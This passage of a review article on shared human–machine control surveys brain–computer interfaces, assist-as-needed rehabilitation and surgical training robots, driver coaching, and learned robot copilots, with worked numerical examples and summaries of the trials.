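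This is closer to supervisory control than to shared control, and if the machine misreads the goal, the error lasts for the whole grasp unless the person can interrupt it. The monkeys never saw the robot and could not correct it. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with continuous brain control, so their results don't show which would be faster or less tiring.

### The case for better decoding

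Some of the most impressive recent results come from efforts to read the brain more accurately instead. If assistance exists to make up for a poor signal, a better signal should reduce the need for it. The user could also do things the machine does not recognise, such as pushing a cup aside or waving.

*A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a 69-year-old man with electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. He controlled three groups of virtual fingers, with the thumb moving in two dimensions, and reached 76 targets a minute once he was used to the task. He then used the virtual fingers to fly a virtual quadcopter through rings. Control by EEG has improved too. *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control at individual finger level* reports on 21 able-bodied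 people who controlled two or three robotic fingers by moving their own fingers or imagining the movement.

Decoders are also becoming more stable. Many need recalibrating every day or two because patterns of brain activity shift. Karunesh Ganguly's group at the University of California, San Francisco, tracked these daily shifts and built a decoder that accounted for them. A man who could not speak or move after a stroke used it to control a robot arm for seven months, according to UCSF's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface*. He could take a cup from a cabinet and hold it up to a water dispenser. Months later, a 15-minute adjustment restored his control.

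The longest test in daily life involves speech and a cursor. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerves that control the muscles. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. Carers spent about 20 minutes a day connecting the equipment. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute and rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

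Neuralink, which makes brain implants, has shown direct control of a wheelchair. DonanımHaber's *Neuralink'ten çığır açan başarı* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which users steered by moving a cursor on a screen, and the chair went faster the further the cursor was from the centre. If the user's attention lapsed, the cursor returned to the centre and the chair slowed to a stop. The user controls both direction and speed, whereas the EEG chairs had to do much of the steering themselves. Layton's *Brit implanted with Elon Musk's Neuralink brain chip praises 'magical' device* reports that some volunteers in the company's trials can also feed themselves with a robot arm, though this doesn't establish how much of the movement the arm contributes.

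These results weaken the claim that brain signals are always too slow and noisy for direct control, but they are less decisive about robot arms. Overshooting with a cursor or virtual finger does no damage, while a robot hand that overshoots can knock over a cup. More dimensions also make control slower. Willsey's participant took 1.33 seconds to reach a target with two dimensions and 1.98 seconds with four, though further practice reduced the four-dimension time to 1.58 seconds. Placing and turning a robot hand takes six dimensions, and closing it takes at least one more.

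The speech decoder also infers much of what the user intends. It estimates the probability of each speech sound from brain activity, and a language model then finds the most likely sequence of words. This is a form of goal inference, similar to inferring which cup a user wants a robotic arm to reach. Some of the progress in decoding therefore comes from moving the assistance inside the decoder. The user can correct the decoder's mistakes by editing the text, but can't undo a robotic arm's mistake once it has spilled the water.

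Better decoding usually requires surgery as well. UCLA Samueli argues that the present benefits of implants do not outweigh their risks and costs. Downey's first participant had her implants removed after 987 days because the skin had retracted around the connectors on her head. By then, her control had declined from ten dimensions to four, so assistance had become more useful to her over time. Downey and colleagues suggest giving the robot more control of the grasp if a user's signal worsens further, although the system would then handle fewer unfamiliar tasks.

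## Training people: help that shrinks as skill grows

A brain–machine interface can help its user for life, but a training device succeeds only if the learner later does well without it. A trainee surgeon will eventually operate without guiding forces, and a stroke patient will have to lift a cup at home without a robot. The machine should therefore have less authority as the learner improves.

Good performance with help is therefore weak evidence of learning. Abbink and colleagues define learning as "a relatively permanent change in knowledge that occurs as a result of experience", so a change that vanishes when the motor switches off does not count. A retention test, which learners take without help some time after training, is the better measure.

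### Why constant help can harm learning

According to the guidance hypothesis, constant help improves performance during practice but can leave the learner worse off once it stops. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, give two reasons. The first is that learners rely on the help. If a motor keeps the hand on target, the learner never has to notice an error early or judge how hard to correct it. The second is that guiding forces change the task. A joystick with a spring pulling it towards the correct path feels and responds differently from a free one, so the learner isn't practising the task they will eventually face.

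People also tend to make less effort when a machine helps them, which Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer call slacking. In one study they cite, people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a stiff gait-training robot than when therapists supported them by hand. In another, stroke patients let a robot do most of the work of lifting their arm. Slacking need not be deliberate. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* attributes it to people saving effort by supplying just enough force to complete the movement.

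There are still good reasons to help. A beginner who fails every time may give up, and one stroke patient asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Help also lets people fit more repetitions into a session and makes walking or driving practice safer. The guidance hypothesis is mainly an argument against help that never changes.

Li, Patoğlu and O'Malley (2009), in *Negative efficacy of fixed gain error reducing shared control for training*, tested fixed-gain guidance, in which the motor responds to a given error with the same force in the last session as in the first. Participants practised hitting targets in a virtual environment for a month. One group had no guidance, and two groups had it for different amounts of time. At the end, guidance had harmed unassisted performance in both guided groups. Li and colleagues had designed the controller around the movements that good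 performance requires, so carelessly chosen forces are unlikely to explain the harm.

*Progressive shared control for training in virtual environments* describes an attempt to fix the problem by adjusting the gain to the learner's performance. The task was again to hit targets with an object that the learner could control only partly and indirectly. Much of learning such a task is getting used to how the object feels, which may be why added forces do harm. After a month, the adjustable guidance had interfered with learning less than two fixed-gain schemes did, but it was not necessarily better than practising without guidance.

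Guidance did better in a steering task. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, non-disabled children drove a powered wheelchair around a circuit marked by a black line, some with guidance that faded over the session and others with none. By the last lap, which everyone drove without help, the guided children had reduced their steering errors more. Very young children had particular trouble controlling speed and direction together, so guidance may have let them practise something they could not yet do. But the test came at the end of the same session, so the advantage may not have lasted.

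### Assist-as-needed

Many designers respond to the guidance hypothesis with assist-as-needed, in which assistance grows with a learner's errors and shrinks as the learner improves. A common version updates the help after every attempt:

next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

The gain, g, determines how much help each error adds. The forgetting factor, f, determines how much of the current help carries over to the next attempt.

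Suppose a patient is trying to raise one arm to a target height while a robot pushes up from below. The error is how far the hand falls short, g is 0.5 newtons per centimetre, and the robot starts with 10 newtons of help. The table uses the same series of errors for two values of f.

| Attempt | Error (cm) | Assistance with f = 0.8 (N) | Assistance with f = 1 (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
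| 2 | 2 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.3 | 14.0 |

When f is 0.8, the robot's help loses a fifth of its strength after each attempt, and only new errors can restore it. If f is 1 and the formula counts only the size of the error, the help never shrinks, so the robot keeps pushing with 14 newtons even after the patient reaches the target on the fifth attempt.

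If the error stays constant, the help settles at the level where each attempt adds as much as it removes. Setting the next assistance equal to the current assistance, A, gives

A = g × error / (1 − f)

For a constant error of 1 centimetre, the help settles at 2.5 newtons when f is 0.8 and at 5 newtons when f is 0.9. When f is 1, the help rises by 0.5 newtons after every attempt until the motor reaches its limit.

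The same arithmetic shows why a forgetting factor below 1 discourages slacking. Suppose that raising the arm takes 10 newtons in total, and that the hand ends up 0.4 centimetres too low for every newton missing. The patient can work hard and supply 8 newtons, or relax and supply none. After enough attempts, the robot's help and the remaining error settle at these values:

| Patient's force | Robot's force, f = 1 | Error, f = 1 | Robot's force, f = 0.8 | Error, f = 0.8 |
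|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 N | 2 N | 0 cm | 1 N | 0.4 cm |
| 0 N | 10 N | 0 cm | 5 N | 2 cm |

When f is 1, a patient who does nothing eventually reaches the target as accurately as one who works hard. When f is 0.8, the robot supplies only half of the missing force, so a relaxed patient's hand stays 2 centimetres too low unless the patient pushes.

Real patients' responses seem to match the arithmetic. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe an arm-training robot whose designers added a forgetting term after stroke patients had let it take over. The patients then made more effort, and their errors rose only slightly. But someone who is too weak to push harder gets the same persistent error as someone who won't, so a low f can discourage the patients who most need help.

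Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind from a model of how people adapt. They looked for the assistance that would keep both the person's errors and the robot's force small. In their model, people also have a forgetting factor. The muscle force someone uses on one step is a fraction of the force on the last step, plus a correction for the last error, so people shed effort too when things are going well. The robot's forgetting factor then works out as

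fR = fH / (1 + λK²)

Here fH is the person's forgetting factor, K is the stiffness of the leg, and λ expresses how much the designer wants to avoid assistance. Because λ and K² are positive, fR is always smaller than fH. The robot therefore has to reduce its help faster than the person reduces their effort. Otherwise the person can relax first and leave the robot doing the work.

Emken and colleagues tested the rule on ten unimpaired people walking on a treadmill. A robot imitated an impairment by pushing the left leg upwards as it swung forward. By partly cancelling this push, the assistance prevented large errors while still letting the walkers learn to counteract it.

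Help could also persist because nobody lifts a foot to exactly the same height at every step. In the earlier example, even a steady 1-centimetre error kept 2.5 newtons of help in place. Emken and colleagues had the software ignore errors within the normal range, so the help could fade to zero. Their experiment supports the mechanism, but it tested healthy people adapting to a push, which is only a rough model of recovery from a stroke.

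### Making errors larger

Some researchers do the opposite and have the robot push learners further off course. They reason that people adapt their movements in response to errors, so a larger error should prompt faster learning. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe an experiment with people who had long-standing arm impairments after a stroke. Participants reached in straighter lines after a robot had exaggerated the curve in their movements than after it had reduced the curve. The improvement was at least temporary, but it is less clear whether it lasted.

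In *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2023), Oquendo, Coad and colleagues compared the two methods in surgical training. They recruited 40 people with less than an hour's experience on any da Vinci robot, and 38 completed the study. Participants used a da Vinci console to move a virtual ring along a curved wire, passing it from one instrument to the other halfway. They had to keep the ring centred on the wire and at right angles to it.

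Everyone began with five attempts without added forces. Over the next four days they made 75 attempts with guidance, with error amplification or with no added force. The guidance acted like a damped spring pulling the hand towards the correct position and angle, and error amplification used the same formula with the signs reversed. On the fifth day, everyone made 20 attempts without added forces. The researchers scored the last five by multiplying time by error, because a surgeon can easily improve one by letting the other get worse.

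| Training | Participants | Performance during training | Final score without forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 13 | Best | Worst |
| No added force | 12 | Between the other two | Significantly better than guidance |
| Error amplification | 13 | Worst | Best, but not by a significant margin |

The guided group did best for four days and worst on the fifth, as the guidance hypothesis predicts. They had made 15 attempts without guidance that day before scoring began, so surprise at its absence does not explain the result. The evidence for error amplification is weaker. The error-amplification group was still improving when training ended, and Oquendo and colleagues think more days might have put it ahead. But it also started slower than the group with no added force, which left it more room to improve.

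The effect of guidance depended on starting skill. After guided training, people who began with poor combined scores did better than people who began with good ones. The reverse was true in the group trained without added forces. Oquendo and colleagues suggest that weaker beginners use guidance to learn the task, while stronger ones use it to complete the task. This fits the idea that people learn most when a task is difficult for them, but not too difficult. The team proposes starting trainees with guidance and then moving them to error amplification, but did not test that sequence.

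Task difficulty may matter too. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which people followed a simple flat path, those who had trained with error amplification did better at first, but all the groups performed about equally well by the end. The 2023 test took place a day after the last session with forces, so it didn't measure what trainees would remember after weeks away from the console. It also didn't measure how they would do with real tissue.

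### Robot training after a stroke

Stroke rehabilitation has produced much larger trials. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, randomly assigned 770 people at four British centres to robot training, therapist-led practice or usual care. All had moderate or severe loss of arm function after a first stroke between a week and five years earlier.

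The robot group trained with the MIT-Manus system, which has modules for the shoulder and elbow, the wrist and the hand, and adjusts its help to what the patient can do. The therapist-led group repeatedly practised everyday tasks that mattered to them. Both groups had 45-minute sessions three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. The main outcome was whether a patient improved by a set amount on a test of grasping, gripping, pinching and larger arm movements. The required gain was smaller for people who started with less function.

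| | Robot training | Therapist-led practice | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 257 | 259 | 254 |
| Successful at three months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Successful at six months | 47% | 54% | 44% |
| Average health and social care cost over six months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. On a separate 66-point scale of arm movement, the robot group scored 2.8 points higher than the usual-care group at three months, after adjustment. Patients still had most of that gain at six months. But the gain was smaller than the 4 or 5 points that clinicians consider important, and it did not carry over into everyday activities. At three months, the robot group did worse at everyday activities than the therapist-led group.

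Rodgers and colleagues suggest that patients practised movements with the robot but not the tasks those movements were for. The programme included no gripping or pinching, and many household jobs, such as making a sandwich, need both hands. Even well-adjusted help is of limited use if the exercise differs too much from what the person needs to do.

RATULS does not show whether shrinking help is better than constant help, because everyone in the robot group had help that adapted. Patients also knew which treatment they were getting, and a fifth of the usual-care group dropped out, twice the proportion in the other groups. In an earlier American trial of the same robot, better movement did lead to better function, but the robot was no more effective than equally intensive therapy designed to imitate its exercises.

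Later work on the RATULS trial focused more on therapists and cost. *Evaluation of the enhanced upper limb therapy programme* examined how therapists chose and pursued patients' personal goals, after patients in that programme had done better than those in usual care on several secondary measures. *Economic evaluation of robot-assisted training versus an enhanced upper limb therapy programme* found little previous evidence on whether robot-assisted training was good value in the UK. In RATULS, it cost more than enhanced therapy or usual care and was no more effective.

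An average result can hide patients who benefit a great deal. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* (Liew, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them by predicting how each patient will respond. Deciding each week for 26 weeks whether to give a single treatment allows about 67 million schedules, far too many for a therapist to compare. Software would instead simulate the patient's recovery under different plans, while the patient and therapist set the goals. It would need records from thousands of patients, and no suitable dataset exists yet. RATULS offers only limited support for this approach because its results did not clearly differ by time since the stroke or initial severity, although the comparisons between these smaller groups were imprecise.

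### Learning to drive

Mistakes that are acceptable in a clinic can be dangerous on a public road. For this reason, and because people expect driver assistance to make driving easier, Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, rules out error amplification in everyday driving. Wada asks whether a system can reduce the driver's workload and build skill at the same time, and proposes that the machine handle what the driver cannot yet manage and leave the driver the parts that are difficult but possible. In Wada's example, the system applies forces to the steering wheel during reverse parking. Drivers parked better with the forces and had also improved once the forces were removed, but Wada concedes that little is known about how to achieve both aims in general.

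The racing experiment in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* divided driving in a similar way. Its 50 participants, none of whom had driven on a racetrack before, drove a simulated two-mile track. The software compared each person's laps driven alone with laps in which the machine contributed 80% of each command, then chose the skill that improved most with help as the one to practise. This follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners are most ready to learn what they can do with assistance but not yet alone. In a separate check with ten participants, the method's choices matched those of a professional racing coach more than 90% of the time.

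The learner then took full control of the chosen skill (steering, braking or the throttle), while the machine still supplied 80% of the other two. The machine therefore gave up all its authority over one control at once, whereas assist-as-needed usually reduces authority gradually. The researchers randomly assigned 30 of the participants to five minutes of either this coaching or practice alone, then tested them over three laps without help.

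| Average change between first and final unassisted laps | Practice alone | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 11 seconds faster | 29 seconds faster |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | 3.4 fewer | 33.5 fewer |
| Laps completed within three minutes | Up 7 percentage points | Up 28 percentage points |

The differences in lap time and line crossings were statistically significant, as was an improvement in smoothness. One participant, however, struggled with the steering during practice and noticed an improvement only in the final laps. Participants found the coaching more challenging than the earlier assistance but about equally helpful, so a learner's comfort may be a poor guide to how much help to give.

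These are large gains for five minutes of practice, but the final laps came straight afterwards and there was no later retention test. The coached drivers also received advice on which skill to practise, and some might have improved as much with the advice alone.

Better car control does not necessarily make someone a safer driver. Abbink and colleagues cite a study in which licensed racing drivers had more police-recorded accidents than other people of similar age, race and sex. Most research on guiding forces deals with continuous control, such as following a path, which is not what a driver who takes too many risks needs to learn.

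### Loss of skill

The month-long experiment by Li and colleagues measured how well learners acquired a skill, and the spinal cord study measured how much effort people made while a robot was helping. Neither tested experts before and after a long period of assistance, so these studies don't show whether long use of assistance erodes skill that people already have.

Warnings that assistance erodes skill rest largely on inference. Abbink and colleagues write that badly implemented shared or traded control may gradually disable operators as they come to rely on it, and Wada warns that excessive use of driver assistance can impede skill. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* cites the 2022 driving debate for the same concern, but the debate's participants acknowledged that there was little direct proof.

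The inference is still reasonable because manual skills fade without practice, although people in the 1958 model-plane experiment soon recovered theirs. A surgeon returning to a technique may have time to practise on a simulator first, but a driver has no such time when the lane-keeping system has just stopped working.

Abbink expects drivers who share control to stay in practice, but both reasons behind the guidance hypothesis could also apply to experts. A driver who steers with a motor's help for years is practising assisted steering, and may stop making the small corrections that the motor makes first.

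Researchers would have to compare experienced people working with and without assistance over months or years to settle the matter. The controlled experiments on healthy people described here lasted a month at most, and the racing experiment gave participants only five minutes of coaching. RATULS followed people for six months, but they were recovering a lost ability rather than maintaining an existing one.

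How much losing a skill matters depends on whether the person will ever need it. Abbink and colleagues see little point in memorising facts and procedures that a computer stores more reliably, unless the computer is likely to fail or be unavailable. In 2018 they thought people should keep physical skills that demand quick adaptation, because machines were still worse than people at them.

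## Machines that learn how to assist

Assist-as-needed control changes how much help a person gets, but the designer still writes the rule. Some roboticists argue that the machine should learn that rule from data and from the person it is helping. A designer cannot list everything someone might want to do in a kitchen, or know in advance that one user overshoots while another reacts late. A correction that helps the first user could make the second user's performance worse.

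### Taking the acceptable action closest to the user's

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an assistant, or copilot, by trial and reward, as the UCLA team later did for its cursor. The copilot learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. The designer supplies part of the reward, such as a penalty for flying too fast, and the user supplies the rest by reporting whether an attempt succeeded. The copilot receives the user's commands along with its sensor readings, so it can learn what the commands imply without a list of possible goals.

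People steer by watching what their commands do, and they lose that feedback if the machine keeps ignoring them. The copilot therefore doesn't always take the action it values most. It discards the actions it values too little and takes the remaining one closest to the user's command. An action a is acceptable if

V(a) ≥ (1 − α) × V(best)

V(a) is the value of action a minus the value of the worst available action, so it is never negative. The tolerance, α, ranges from 0 to 1.

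Suppose a user steers a drone 40 degrees to the left, and the copilot gives the possible angles these values:

| Angle to the left | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 90 | 70 | 45 | 0 |

The tolerance then determines how much of the turn the user gets.

| Tolerance α | Lowest acceptable value | Angle the drone takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0° |
| 0.2 | 80 | 10° |
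| 0.4 | 60 | 20° |
| 0.6 | 40 | 30° |
| 1 | 0 | 40° |

This rule works more like an active constraint with a learned boundary than like input mixing by weighted average. At a tolerance of 0.2, a user who asks for 10 degrees gets exactly 10, whereas an average would pull even a good command towards the machine's choice.

Reddy and colleagues tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot had no information about the flags, so it had to infer the landing site from the player's commands. With a tolerance of 0.6, every participant landed more often and crashed less often than when playing alone. They also landed more often than the copilot did by itself, but crashed more often too.

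In a second test, four people tried to land a real quadcopter on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. The copilot was given the position of the pad but not the object the user wanted to film. Participants turned the camera towards the object, then let the copilot fly to the pad. They succeeded more often with help, though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from so few people mainly anecdotal. The test was also closer to traded control than to shared control, because the tolerance was 1 while the user pressed a key and 0 otherwise.

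In simulation, Bayesian goal inference helped more than learning everything from scratch when the designers already had a list of possible goals and a roughly correct model of the user.

### Adding noise and removing it

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it usually takes so many attempts that engineers train the copilot with a simulated user. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither a reward nor a simulated user. The researchers trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, on recordings of good behaviour. Software added random noise to the recorded actions, and the network learned to remove it. The recordings covered many goals, but the researchers hid the goals from the network, so it learned only what competent actions look like in each situation.

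To help a user, the software adds noise to the user's command, and the network turns the result into something closer to a competent action. The first step is

noisy command = √(1 − b²) × user's command + b × random noise

Here b is the weight, from 0 to 1, of the noise, which follows a standard bell curve. Suppose the recordings show operators passing an obstacle by steering firmly left (−1) or firmly right (+1), and a hesitant user gives a command of 0.3. When b is 0.2, the noisy command still points right 93% of the time, and the network can strengthen it into a firm right turn. When b is 0.6, it points right only 66% of the time. When b is 1, nothing remains of the user's command, and the robot is as likely to go left as right.

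The amount of noise therefore sets how much authority the machine has. In the experiments, adding more noise at first raised the success rate because the movements became more competent. Beyond a certain point, the success rate fell because the copilot's movements no longer reflected where the user wanted to go.

| Who was in control | Task | Success alone | Success with the copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
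| Simulated pilot that sometimes acts at random | Lunar Lander | 21% | 68% |
| Simulated pilot that is slow to change its action | Lunar Lander | 21% | 75% |
| 17 people | Lunar Lander | 2% | 32% |
| 17 people | Flying to a target in the same game | 17% | 35% |
| 14 people | Placing a ring on one of two posts with a real robot arm | 89% | 100% |

The real arm was easy enough to control without help, so speed is more informative there. The copilot cut the average number of steps by about a third. Removing the noise takes computing time for every command. *FlashBack* (2025) reduces that time with a consistency model, a related kind of network that needs fewer steps to remove the noise.

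### Treating an override as information

A machine can also learn from its user's overrides. Suppose a robot plans to carry a mug along a 100-centimetre path, 40 centimetres of which pass over a laptop. The user pushes the arm around the laptop, which lengthens the path to 120 centimetres. The user apparently prefers 20 extra centimetres of travel to 40 centimetres over the laptop. When the software plans the next path, it can therefore penalise each centimetre over the laptop at least as much as half a centimetre of extra travel.

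A single push can have several explanations, however. The user may have slipped, or may have been avoiding a cable beside the laptop. The software should therefore change its estimate only partly after each override, and use later overrides in other situations to rule out some of the explanations. *SARI* (2022) applies this longer-term learning to a robot that helps the same person repeatedly.

In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) used an even simpler signal. Twelve people controlled a simulated robot arm by looking at a screen while a webcam filmed their eyes. After each attempt, they pressed a button to report success or failure. The researchers had already trained the arm, without a user, to flip switches, open a shelf door to reach objects and turn a valve, so the software only had to learn what each person's gaze meant.

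When an attempt succeeded, the software took the result as the user's goal. It assumed that the failed attempts just before had the same goal and worked out what the arm should have done. In under ten minutes of use, it learned to turn 128 measurements of gaze into commands for seven joints. Most participants succeeded more often with it than with a version that did not adapt. Some looked straight at the target, while others looked at distant parts of the screen to distinguish one target from another, which a designer would hardly have predicted. But if a user gives up and tries something easier, the software will learn incorrectly from the earlier failures.

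### Help from large robot models

Engineers can now start from a vision-language-action model instead of training a copilot separately for each task. Such a model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It can handle many tasks but often fails when a scene differs from its training data.

In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) blend the model's movements with a person's commands as the robot moves, without retraining the model. They tested three ways of dividing authority in a study with 14 people and a real robot. The best result was 77.4% success, compared with 34.5% when people controlled the robot alone and 8.3% when the model controlled it alone. An experienced user with quadriplegia did at least as well with blended control as without it, and finished sooner. The model's low success rate on its own suggests that these tasks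 were particularly hard for it, so the study shows how well a person can correct the model on tasks it usually fails, but not how much help it needs in familiar conditions.

*Assistron* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but treats the user's command as a noisy measurement of the movement the user wants. The designer sets how noisy. In a simplified case where both estimates follow bell curves, the combined speed is

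speed = (user's speed / su² + model's speed / sm²) / (1/su² + 1/sm²)

where su and sm are the standard deviations of the user's command and the model's proposal. Suppose the user commands 4 centimetres per second and the model proposes 10.

| su | sm | Combined speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

The first two rows show the effect of the designer's setting. In the third, the model is less certain, so the user gains authority without the designer changing anything.

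*Assistron* switches between letting the model work alone and combining its movements with the user's commands. In one demonstration, the robot worked by itself more than half the time. The user stepped in to guide a pen over a cup, and later to help the arm back away from a drawer so that it could reach a grape. In a user study that compared Assistron with a joystick and with the model alone, Assistron reduced workload. The system could also prompt the user for help when the model's confidence is low, but this would miss failures where the model is confidently wrong.

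Large models also help with goals that nobody listed in advance. *Casper* (2025) uses models trained on images and text to infer what a robot's operator is trying to do. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) leaves more to the robot. The user chooses what the robot should do through brain signals, and the robot works out how to do it, so they take turns instead of sharing control of the movement.

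One of the broadest demonstrations with a disabled user relied less on learning. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, built for a man who drives his wheelchair with his wrist and controlled the robot with his mouth. At Cybathlon 2024, a competition for assistive technology, he completed nine of ten everyday tasks within the time limit. At home, he used the robot to heat a meal in a microwave, pour a glass of water and put a straw in it.

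The robot could walk to an object and pick it up by itself, but its user controlled the delicate movements directly. The engineers let only one of them have control at a time to avoid conflicting commands. They expected learned methods to struggle in unfamiliar situations, and cameras to miss thin or transparent objects. The system suited this particular user largely because he and the engineers had revised the controls together for months.

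### When both sides adapt

A user who notices that a robot arm drifts left will start aiming to the right. If the machine also corrects the drift, the two corrections add up and the arm goes too far right, even though each was sensible on its own.

Suppose a cursor lands 4 centimetres to the right of its target. After every attempt, the user corrects a fraction p of the error and the machine corrects a fraction q. The next error is then

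next error = (1 − p − q) × current error

| User's correction p | Machine's correction q | Errors over four attempts (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4, 0.4, 0.04, 0.004 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 4, −1.2, 0.4, −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4, 0.4, 0.04, 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 4, −4.8, 5.8, −6.9 |

In the second row, the error shrinks much faster than when the user learns alone, which is why designers want both sides to learn. In the last row, the user and the machine would each settle if it adapted alone, but their errors grow when they adapt together.

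Studies of brain and body interfaces find a similar trade-off. In the simulations of *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, the user and interface settled fastest when the interface adapted at the user's rate. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reviews models in which badly matched rates make the pair unstable. In experiments it reviews, completely retraining the decoder every day disrupted users' learning, while occasional adjustments let them develop much the same skill as with a fixed decoder.

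Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, question whether the machine needs to keep adapting. Under the assumptions of their model, mutual adaptation can't beat the best fixed decoder combined with the best learning by the user. But a designer rarely knows the best decoder in advance, and brain signals drift. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes an experiment in which ten people used a brain–machine interface whose decoder updated itself from their brains' responses to errors. Accuracy rose by about 20% over six hours. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, warns that rapid updates can undo what the user has learned, and favours decoders that are stable and easy to learn over those that score best on recorded data.

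Researchers at the University of Washington studied the problem with people who moved a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes how they modelled the user and decoder as two players that each adjust to the other. Orange's *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* apparently describes the same experiment. The decoder recalibrated every 20 seconds, and when it changed quickly, performance fell and users' muscle patterns changed less. Orange's explanation is that the decoder changed faster than people could follow.

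Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, shows that the experiment's data describe how the user and decoder behaved together but can't establish how the user learned. The researchers estimated each person's strategy from the relationship between muscle activity and what was on the screen. Changing the decoder also changes how the cursor moves, so the estimate can change when the person's strategy hasn't, or stay the same when it has. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to separate the user's learning from the decoder's effects.

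The user and machine may also settle on a result other than the one the user wants. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) looked for a method that would reach the user's preferred result. Their 140 participants moved a mouse to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible. The circle's size depended on both the mouse and a setting that the machine controlled, but the machine could observe only the mouse.

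The machine first holds its setting still while the user finds the best mouse position. It then links its setting to the mouse, so the user can move both. Suppose the circle is smallest when mouse and setting are both at 0, and the machine's setting is 0.6. With the link on, the user does best by moving the mouse to −0.3, which brings the setting down to 0.3. The machine keeps the new setting and repeats the process, halving its error each time. In the experiments, it reliably approached the best setting within ten rounds. But the researchers had told people what to aim for, and real users may have several aims or change their minds.

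The same mathematics can work against the user. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested three learning algorithms on people. One of them could steer person and machine to the result that was best for the machine, even though participants were still responding as well as they could to what they saw. A stable partnership therefore does not show that the machine has learned what its user wants.

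### Unfamiliar users and situations

Learned help can be hard to predict. Reddy's participants found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and prone to over-stabilising the spacecraft, which slowed its descent. Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems can erode trust if they are unpredictable or often override people without a clear reason. Yoneda's participants rated flying with their copilot as more consistent and trustworthy than flying without one, but this is a low standard because unassisted players crashed 98% of the time in that game. The ratings also do not show that learned help is easier to predict than a simple fixed rule.

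Training on simulated users causes a different problem. Reddy and colleagues trained copilots with several simulated pilots, then paired the copilots with different pilots. One pilot signalled the direction of the landing site but ignored gravity, and another flew well but was slow to change its actions.

| Pilot used in training | Success when helping the signalling pilot | Success when helping the slow pilot |
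|---|---|---|
| Signalling pilot | 46% | 31% |
| Slow pilot | 0% | 31% |
| None | 2% | 29% |

A copilot trained with the slow pilot was useless to the signalling pilot. Reddy and colleagues therefore first trained the copilot without a pilot, then adjusted it to each human participant. Yoneda and colleagues leave users out of training, which avoids fitting the copilot to the wrong user. Tests with simulated users can still give misleading results. With help, Yoneda's simulated pilots landed about 70% of the time, but real people landed only 32% of the time.

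The hardest objection to answer is that learned help has no guarantee outside its training data. Yoneda's method depends on the recordings including what the user wants to do, much as goal inference depends on the user's goal being on its list. Yoneda and colleagues give a mathematical bound, adapted from work on image editing, on how far the final action is likely to be from the user's command. The bound doesn't limit how dangerous the result can be, since even a small change to the command may be enough to hit something.

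Engineers can instead put limits around the learned policy, as they do around a surgeon's hand with an active constraint. Ordinary software checks each movement before the robot makes it, and replaces any movement that breaks a limit with the nearest one that does not. For example, a robot that can brake at a metres per second squared, and is d metres from an obstacle, must go no faster than

v = √(2·a·d)

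If a is 1, the limit is 1 metre per second at half a metre from the obstacle and 0.4 metres per second at 8 centimetres. The limit holds whatever the network outputs, as long as the sensors detect the obstacle, the brakes work as expected and the software reacts without delay. It can prevent collisions but not errors made at a safe speed, such as picking up the wrong cup.

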